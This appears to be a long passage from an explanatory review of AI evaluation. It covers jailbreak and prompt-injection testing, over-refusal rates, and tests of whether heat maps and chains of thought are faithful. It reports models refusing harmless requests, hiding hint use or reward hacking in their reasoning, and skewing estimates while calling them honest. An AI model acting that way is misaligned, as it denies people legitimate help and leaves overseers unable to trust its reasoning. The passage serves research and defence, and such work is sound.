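In the first case this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1%. The result is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false alarm rate. An estimate of 2.5% instead of 2% would give 0.4%. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a statistical framework for assessing the reliability of automated graders.

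A response can also look like a successful attack but be useless to the attacker. A grader that only checks whether the model refused will count confident but wrong instructions as dangerous help. In one dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, a researcher shared examples of supposedly dangerous outputs. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the others contained only general information that was already publicly available. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, so an outside expert would be a better judge. A grader without expertise can also judge a dangerous response harmless by missing the one detail that an attacker needed.

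### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Testers therefore also need a set of harmless requests that resemble the prohibited ones, such as a question about storing household chemicals safely. The share of these that the model refuses is its over-refusal rate. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for national security and public safety risks, is based on this reasoning. The paper argues that evaluators need to know both how far safeguards prevent harmful responses and how far they still allow helpful ones.

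Models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a system card is a developer's published account of its tests on a model) reports that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

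Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with extra protection against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of that protection in Mythos for organisations it has vetted. When a query triggered the extra safeguards in Fable 5, a less capable model answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and that some of the queries were harmless.

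Because misuse is rare, safeguards with even a small error rate can interrupt many more harmless users than misusers. If one session in 10,000 involves misuse and the safeguards trigger in 1% of the harmless sessions, then in a million sessions they stop at most 100 misusers and interrupt about 10,000 other people. Safeguards can also reduce a model's ability on harmless tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line. Cyber safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score there by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

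### What happens over many attempts

An attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
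| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

If a model's safeguards fail once in a thousand attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. With a tenfold lower failure rate, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which may not matter much if a program is making them.

Real attempts are not independent, however. VentureBeat reported prompt injection results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. When the agent operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would exceed 78% by the eighth attempt and be nearly 100% by the 200th. The measured rate by the 200th was 78.6%,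 or 57.1% with safeguards.

This is probably because some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If an attack always worked in 20% of scenarios and never in the rest, the success rate would be 20% after one attempt and still 20% after a thousand. The formula would then overstate the risk on average, but badly understate the chance of success for anyone who had found one of the vulnerable scenarios.

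Attempts can also depend on each other because attackers learn from refusals, which makes their later attempts more likely to succeed, and because a developer may suspend an account after several suspicious requests. Testers should therefore measure success after one, ten and a hundred attempts instead of calculating the last two figures from the first.

### Why fixed tests age

Once testers publish a list of attacks, developers can train their models on it or build filters that recognise it. The score then improves, but the model may be no more resistant to other attacks. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter in Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Blocking it mattered because the technique had prompted US export controls on the model, but the figure is little evidence of how well the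 model would resist a new technique.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues classed 170 of the 210 benchmarks they studied as tests of risks that researchers already knew about, usually with predetermined prompts. Only 33 examined risks that researchers anticipated but did not yet understand well, for example by searching for new forms of a known attack. Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences tuned to fixed attacks often work less well against attackers who adapt to those defences.

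Testers who adapt find more failures because they can see which part of the defence responded and focus on the other parts. When FAR.AI brought in people with jailbreaking expertise, the number of universal jailbreaks rose about tenfold for some models. But the results of adaptive tests depend on who did the testing, so a fixed list is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while an adaptive test gives a better idea of what a determined attacker could do.

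In adaptive tests, the effort an expert needs to break a model's safeguards is a useful measure of resistance. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that, by December 2025, testers at the AI Security Institute had broken the safeguards of every leading model they examined. However, the time they needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours between some models released six months apart. Breaking safeguards took about five hours for requests related to biological misuse, but ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and capability accounted for under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the gains to developers' investment in safeguards.

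### Results for chat models in 2026

FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in dollars. For a ranking launched in July 2026, it tested four leading models under identical conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts that a program assembled from known techniques. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
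|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |

The differences are too large to be an artifact of the method, but the dollar amounts are rough. They assume an attacker who puts in little effort, and FAR.AI says a skilled one could probably find far more vulnerabilities. It also does not treat $14,000 as proof that a model is safe. The least resistant models may matter more to society than the most resistant, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another.

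Developers' own figures are harder to compare. SecurityWeek reports that in OpenAI's testing GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol declined 59%. Yet Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test. Both results can be correct, since many separate attempts may succeed without any single technique working on three quarters of the requests. OpenAI may also have chosen harder attacks or tested the model without all the filters used in deployment.

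Anthropic's results also depend on what surrounds the model. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's public website, where every conversation begins with safety instructions, than without those instructions. Anthropic also reports no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity" for Fable 5.1. These results go out of date quickly, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version only ten weeks later.

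### Agents that read untrusted content

Agents need a separate test because harmful instructions may come from someone other than the user. An agent that books a trip reads web pages written by strangers, and any of those pages could contain instructions planted for the agent, known as a prompt injection. The tester places such instructions in the material the agent reads and counts how often the agent follows them.

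Results have improved quickly. According to The Decoder, attackers in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios involving agents that use a web browser. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of this kind.

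If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers may also use methods that the sample lacks, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

A single figure for an agent can also mislead because resistance can vary with the environment. Attackers eventually defeated Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases when it worked through a computer screen, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. A company that uses agents for both kinds of work needs both figures.

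### Capability, safeguards and actual misuse

A test can measure what a model could do for an attacker without safeguards, or how hard the safeguards are to bypass. Neither result shows how much misuse actually occurs, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one of these three things for evidence about another.

The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. It used the network to measure capability and published the results in December 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

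| Model | Completed runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The result is striking because a human attacker would have had to find a route that the network's builders had not put there. But the AI Security Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

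Testers switch safeguards off because they can't learn what a model is able to do if it refuses. Those abilities matter because someone may later find a way past the refusal or steal the model. Anthropic likewise tests Mythos to learn the model's underlying capabilities and Fable to learn what the public will experience.

Capability tests can be inconclusive. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards in a simulated influence campaign, and the model scored within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic drew no conclusion because the test seemed too easy to reveal differences between strong models and its targets were simulated people.

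A model can become both more capable and more resistant to misuse. GPT-6 Astra broke into the network that GPT-5.6 Sol could not breach, and it also declined a larger share of jailbreak attempts. Whether the newer model is more dangerous in use depends on how much each change matters and how many people try to misuse it. Estimating expected harm from test results also requires estimating how much damage each successful misuse would do.

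Evidence about actual misuse has to come from how people use deployed models. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past its safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. Such a review can find only what the company's methods detect, and nobody can carry one out for a model that people download and run on their own computers. FAR.AI notes that people have already used models to help plan terrorist attacks and develop ways of breaking into computer systems. These cases show that misuse happens, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many others went unnoticed.

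### Harmful projects made of harmless requests

All the success rates above assume that a grader can recognise a harmful request or answer, but some projects are harmful only as a whole. A fraudster might ask for a polite letter in the style of a bank, then a translation, then a program that sorts a mailing list by age. Honest people make each of these requests every day. Misuse tests do not include such requests, and over-refusal tests count answering them as correct.

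Refusing more often would be a poor remedy. Suppose the fraudster's project takes five requests. If the model refuses 1% of requests of this kind, the fraudster gets through all five without a refusal 95% of the time. If the model refused 20%, the fraudster would still get through all five about a third of the time, and could repeat a refused request or take it to another model. The model would also refuse one in five honest requests of the same kind.

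Testing whole conversations helps to some extent. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a user's final goal earlier than previous models did, for instance by asking what something is for before starting work. But users can lie about their purpose, and Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Conversation tests also don't cover projects that someone has spread across several accounts or several companies' models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers disclose such omissions, as the developers of one jailbreak benchmark do for manipulation over several turns, but they found that developers document blind spots for only about a third of benchmarks.

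A better test measures how much a model helps with a whole harmful project. Testers choose a harmful goal, let some participants pursue it with the model and others without it, and compare how far each group gets. The AI Security Institute has developed a related approach that measures how much models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Tests like these are slow, and the testers already know that the project is harmful. A developer looking at real requests has to work out the user's goal first. This may mean linking a user's conversations over weeks, which reduces privacy and risks accusing people whose projects are innocent.

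## How can one test whether an explanation of an output is true?

Tests of accuracy, fairness and misuse compare a system's outputs with the outputs it should have given. Explanations are harder to score because nobody has a list of the true reasons behind a large model's outputs, so testers have to rely on indirect evidence.

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, and faithful if it reflects what produced the output. A radiologist will find a heat map plausible if it highlights the collapsed lung on an X-ray, even if the model responded to the chest tube. A heat map that highlights the tube seems medically wrong but may be faithful. Plausible but unfaithful explanations are more dangerous than implausible but faithful ones, because the reader has no reason to look further.

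### Dividing the credit

Many feature attributions use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from a baseline input in which every feature is absent, adds the features one at a time, and records how much the output rises when each one arrives. That rise can depend on which features are already present, so the calculation covers every possible order and takes the average:

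credit for a feature = average over all orders of (output just after adding it − output just before)

Twenty features can arrive in more than two quintillion orders, so practical programs such as SHAP approximate the average.

Suppose two models score a patient's risk from two factors, a and b, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| | Model f | Model g |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 10a + 10b + 20ab | 20a + 20b |
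| Output when a = b = 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Rise from b if it arrives first | 10 | 20 |
| Rise from b if it arrives second | 30 | 20 |
| Shapley credit for b | 20 | 20 |
| Output if b becomes 0 | 10 | 20 |

The same figures hold for a, so both models give the patient a score of 40 and both explanations credit each factor with 20. If treatment removes b, the score falls by 30 in f and by 20 in g. A doctor who read the credit as the benefit of removing b would be right about g but would underestimate the benefit in f, where the two factors reinforce each other.

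In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their result covers methods that are complete, meaning that the credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and linear, meaning that the credits for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate credits. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the actual input, and it also gives 20 and 20 for both models above. For model types as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the example, the doctor could set b to 0 and run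 the model again.

Methods also disagree because they measure different things. A plain gradient measures how fast the output rises when a feature increases slightly. In a third model, 30a + 20b², again with a = b = 1, the gradient is 30 for a and 40 for b, so b looks more important. The Shapley credits are 30 for a and 20 for b, so a looks more important. Both calculations are correct, but a bank that had to give a rejected applicant the "main reason" for a decision could name either feature, depending on its choice of method.

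### Randomising the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test heat maps, also called saliency maps. They took a network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones. They worked back from the output layer in 17 stages and drew a new heat map after each.

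In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those images. Since the labels were random, the networks could only memorise them, and on new images they did no better than guessing. Their heat maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which works from a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however many layers the team randomised. For the same randomised network, one method's map lost its structure while another's still showed a clear outline of a bird, so the two explanations were incompatible.

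Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the team had randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible, but the signs of the credits (whether a pixel counted for or against the answer) no longer matched the originals. An analyst who looked at the picture without comparing the numbers might have missed the change. Adebayo and colleagues point out that several methods in effect multiply the gradient by the input image, so the image's outlines remain visible whatever the gradient is. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained model. People can easily mistake such a picture for an explanation, because they expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's edges.

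Passing the randomisation check is much weaker evidence about an explanation method than failing it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls the check the bare minimum for such a method. A program that turned the model's weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because the pattern would change with the weights. The result also depends on the model. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method passed on a simple network trained on artificial images. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) concludes that the outcome depended more on the detector than on the explanation method. A hospital would therefore have to repeat the check on its own model.

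### Deleting the important parts

Another test is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's score falls. If a heat map highlights the pixels that matter, blanking them should lower the score more than blanking other pixels at random.

Deleting features to test an explanation can mislead because it creates unfamiliar inputs. A photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike the training images, so the model's score may fall because of the hole itself and not because of what it covered. ROAR ("remove and retrain") addresses this by deleting the top-ranked features from all the training and test images and training a new model on the altered training images. The new model has seen such holes in training, so any remaining loss of accuracy reflects lost information.

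A model retrained without the inputs an explanation identifies as important may work differently from the original. Suppose a patient's record gives weight in both kilograms and pounds, and the original model uses only the kilograms. An explanation that attributes the output to the kilograms column is correct. But if a tester deletes that column and retrains the model, the new model will use pounds and be just as accurate, so the explanation will fail the test because accuracy didn't drop.

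Researchers also find the same kind of redundancy when they delete features inside a model. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. It found 15 internal features that each responded strongly to a particular name. Deleting one weakened the model's preference for that name, so the features contributed to the answer, but they weren't necessary for it, because the model was still right on 98% of the prompts with all 15 deleted.

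Munigety then changed the wording and the names. The features mostly responded as before, but deleting them had much less effect on the output. An explanation that passes a deletion test on familiar data can therefore become false on shifted data without any visible sign. The study covers one small model and one task, so it gives little indication of how often this happens.

### Stability and planted causes

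A stability test changes the input slightly, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph, and checks whether the explanation stays similar. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier teams who showed that an attacker can manipulate a heat map. An explanation that someone can manipulate is poor evidence in a dispute over a decision.

A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. An edge detector, for example, is very stable but explains nothing about the model. And if a small change in the input switches the model from one reason to another, a faithful explanation should change too. Testers therefore need to check how much the model's behaviour changed before they treat a change in the explanation as a fault.

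Because there is no list of a model's true reasons to check an explanation against, the most direct test is to train a model to rely on a known cause and see whether the explanation method finds it. Kina and Petersen's network, trained on images in which tubes and collapsed lungs mostly occurred together, would suit such a test. For language models, researchers run auditing games. One team trains a hidden habit or goal into a model, and another looks for it with and without an interpretability tool.

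Causes planted by narrow training may be unusually easy to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would this change your answer?* that such training tends to leave an obvious trace. For example, if a model has learned to conceal a secret word, the word may be active inside the model even though it is not in the prompt, and an auditor can look for that mismatch. The cause of an ordinary mistake is more often already in the prompt.

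### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues instead ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. A tester can run this check with people, as the next section describes, or with another AI model. A prediction can turn out to be wrong, unlike a judgment of how convincing a heat map looks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable in this way.

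One program searches real conversations for odd behaviour and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a short piece of code could produce. The code's parameter names, "max" and "min", caused the error. When the program renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts.

The team turned thousands of such experiments into questions about whether an edit would change a given behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, answered them first from the conversation alone and then with help from one of three tools that interpret a model's internal activity. All three tools had worked in auditing games, but none improved the predictions here. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. One tool's descriptions included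 that link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The comparison with the unaided predictor is essential because a good predictor may not need the explanation. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, the test covers only causes that someone can check by editing the prompt, and in those cases nobody needs the tool. Interpretability tools would be most valuable for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had classified the situation as a possible test. The result is discouraging for such uses but doesn't rule them out.

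### The hint test

A language model's chain of thought is an especially plausible explanation because it reads like a person thinking. Many researchers accept it as a true one. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into their models or data also treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

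The usual test of its faithfulness plants a cause in the prompt. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 models with downloadable weights:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion.
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

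The faithfulness rate is the share of cases in which a model's reasoning mentions a hint that the model used. Young reports that a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues found rates of just 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The Anthropic team also examined reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring instead of doing the task. When training increased the models' use of hints for reward hacking, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

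Young found higher acknowledgment rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and they depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment.

Young graded the same 10,276 cases in two ways and found that the definition matters a great deal. One grader, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other first searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three AI models.

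| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| **All cases** | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Reasoning that mentions a professor and then gives other grounds for the answer would pass a word search, but it might not satisfy a stricter reader. The choice of grader also changes how the models rank, as Qwen3.5-27B came seventh of the 12 models with the first grader and top with the second.

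Ordinary users may see less than either grader did. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Other tests edit the model's written reasoning instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the answer had not depended on the text. But a capable model may not need written reasoning for an easy question, so it can score low on this test even if the steps it wrote accurately describe how it solved the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines this measure with other models.

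As with feature attribution, the tests give conflicting results. Young cites earlier work in which measures of faithfulness diverged on the same data. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that training a model to do well on one measure may not help on another. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that gained 35 percentage points on a hint test but only two on a more general test.

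### From faithfulness to monitorability

OpenAI measures monitorability, a more modest property than faithfulness. Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's reasoning, usually another AI model, can predict a chosen fact about the model's behaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with long multiplication. A model may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its written reasoning is then incomplete, and so not fully faithful, but any reader who knows the fact can still follow it.

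The score is sensitivity multiplied by specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cases showing the behaviour that are flagged by the reader, and specificity is the share of cases not showing it that the reader clears. A reader that flags everything has a specificity of zero, so it scores zero.

Hint tests need an adjustment, because nobody can tell whether a hint caused any single answer. As *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains, testers can only estimate a minimum share from many responses:

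share of hinted answers due to the hint ≥ (rate with hint − rate without hint) / rate with hint

Suppose a model chooses answer B 20% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. At least (50 − 20)/50, or 60%, of the hinted B answers are due to the hint, so the reader should flag at least that many. If it flags 45% of the hinted B answers, its sensitivity is 45/60, or 75%. With a specificity of 90%, its score is 0.75 × 0.90, or about 0.68.

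The estimate is unreliable when a hint has little effect. With 30 responses per condition, some useless hints will look effective by chance, and the reader loses points for missing an influence that never existed. For this reason, monitorability seemed to drop sharply late in training in one OpenAI evaluation. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the responses to decide whether a hint works and the rest to calculate the score. After that change, too few valid questions remained to report results from late in training.

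OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of this kind in 24 test environments. Some include a planted hint. In others, the reader must identify which of a few possible solutions the model followed, or predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether it cheats on a coding task. In almost every setting, a reader did much better with the chain of thought than with the model's actions and answers alone, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The clearest weakness was on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

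Other developers now use the evaluations OpenAI has released. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the model Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash at similar output lengths. Beam scored about 0.90 on one test and GLM scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but both scored low on a test of conformity. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one released test that looks for misbehaviour in the output, so the test could not produce a score.

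Predicting one fact about a response is also easier than knowing which steps led to the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of a step by restarting a model 50 times from just before it and 50 times from just after, and comparing how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost alike, since each suggested there might be an earlier mistake. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the original, correct answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. AI models that read the text identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell far short of the accuracy the measurements would have allowed. The method counts a step as unimportant if the model would have written it anyway, even if the solution depends on it. The experiments also used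 small models and mostly mathematics.

### When the model needs to write

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the strongest defence of reasoning text. It argues that the hints in earlier tests were too easy to use. A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so the hint's absence from the reasoning is unsurprising. But planning a sabotage probably takes enough steps that a model would have to write some of them out.

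METR tested models on mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts and supplied clues to the answers, so a right answer meant the model had used the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of which the models could not decode without written reasoning. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 responses where the clue required reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps for decoding it.

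This result uses a relaxed standard, under which showing the steps is enough. When METR counted reasoning as faithful only if it acknowledged the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. The relaxed standard may be the right one for oversight, because a supervisor needs to notice the behaviour whether or not the model acknowledges it. An AI detector that was given the reasoning but not the clue recognised 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and 96.2% of those that did not. It did nearly as well on clues simple enough to need no reasoning.

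As with the misuse graders described earlier, most of the detector's alarms would be false if the behaviour were rare. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often. The study tested three models from 2025, but its results held up when METR made modest attempts to get the models to obscure their reasoning.

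### Bias without a hint

Newer models often ignore planted hints, so the hint test has few cases to score. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences that come from a model's own preferences. The team asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet in which a donation would go to a good or a bad cause, depending on which side of a threshold the estimate fell. The threshold was the median of the model's ordinary estimates, and the team swapped the good and bad sides in half the prompts, so an unbiased model would land on the good side half the time.

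Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. Gemini's reasoning often included explicit statements that it was aiming for the good cause, while Claude's usually included a promise to estimate honestly. In one case, an estimate below 40 million favored the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly describing it as honest.

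Betley and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models, because they designed the tasks mainly by testing Claude and because a model with weaker preferences has less to disclose. They could read only summaries of most commercial models' reasoning, but they examined Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning on this task and found that it almost never acknowledged the influence.

A more realistic question produced a similar effect. When a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability if the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than if the user was considering OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards their own developer. In its reasoning, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that the conflict had affected its estimate. The hiring study by Karvonen and Marks similarly found that models' reasoning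 did not disclose the influence of race and gender.

These cases test METR's defence at its weakest point, because a model needs no elaborate plan to favour a number or a name. A careful reader of the giraffe reasoning could notice the estimate moving towards the threshold, regardless of any promises in the text. But when Betley and colleagues applied a monitorability analysis like OpenAI's to the task, Claude models were generally the hardest to monitor. The team could measure the bias only by comparing many answers to prompts with opposite incentives, and even then could not tell which individual answers the bias had changed.

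## Do explanations reveal hidden faults before they cause errors?

A faithful explanation has little practical use if it doesn't help anyone notice a fault. In the chest-tube case, heat maps highlighted the tubes, but researchers knew what to look for because a radiologist had found the fault years earlier by reviewing patients whom a model had missed. It is harder to use an explanation to find a fault that nobody suspects, or to predict which inputs a model will get wrong.

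### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in three image tasks: judging bone age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital's tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and appeared with only one class, such as children before puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the shortcut, the team added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model faulty if more than 85% of those images switched to the shortcut's class, and sound if fewer than 10% did.

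The team then compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. On their similarity score, two random images get almost 0, and anything above 0.75 is high. The table shows the scores for images that contained the tag.

| Heat-map method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, sound model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
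| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also when the model did not, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's map was closer to the ideal map for the sound model than for the faulty one. Guided BackProp, which had failed the randomisation test described earlier, scored highest for both models. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even though the testers knew it was there.

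An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may check only X-rays without one, so the maps can't highlight it. On hand X-rays without a tag, three of the four methods gave different maps for the faulty and sound models, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. But an engineer rarely has a sound model for comparison, and the difference would not point to a tag.

Two other kinds of explanation had the same limitation. The first measures how strongly an output depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes. It detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms, but only when the user thought to test for them. The second lists the training images that most influenced an output, but it helps only if the user starts from an image that contains the shortcut.

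The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for release, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The team warned some of them about possible shortcuts. Without an explanation, the median rating for the faulty model was 4. Among people who received no warning, the median was 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. Only people who received both the warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the model, with a median of 2.

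Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective against an unknown shortcut. The ratings are slightly more encouraging, since people who had not been warned of a shortcut rated the sound model a point higher than the faulty one when they saw heat maps or concept scores. But a lukewarm rating of 3 for the faulty model might not stop its release. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task and argues, against Adebayo and colleagues, that some may detect unknown shortcuts.

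### Explanations that hide a bias

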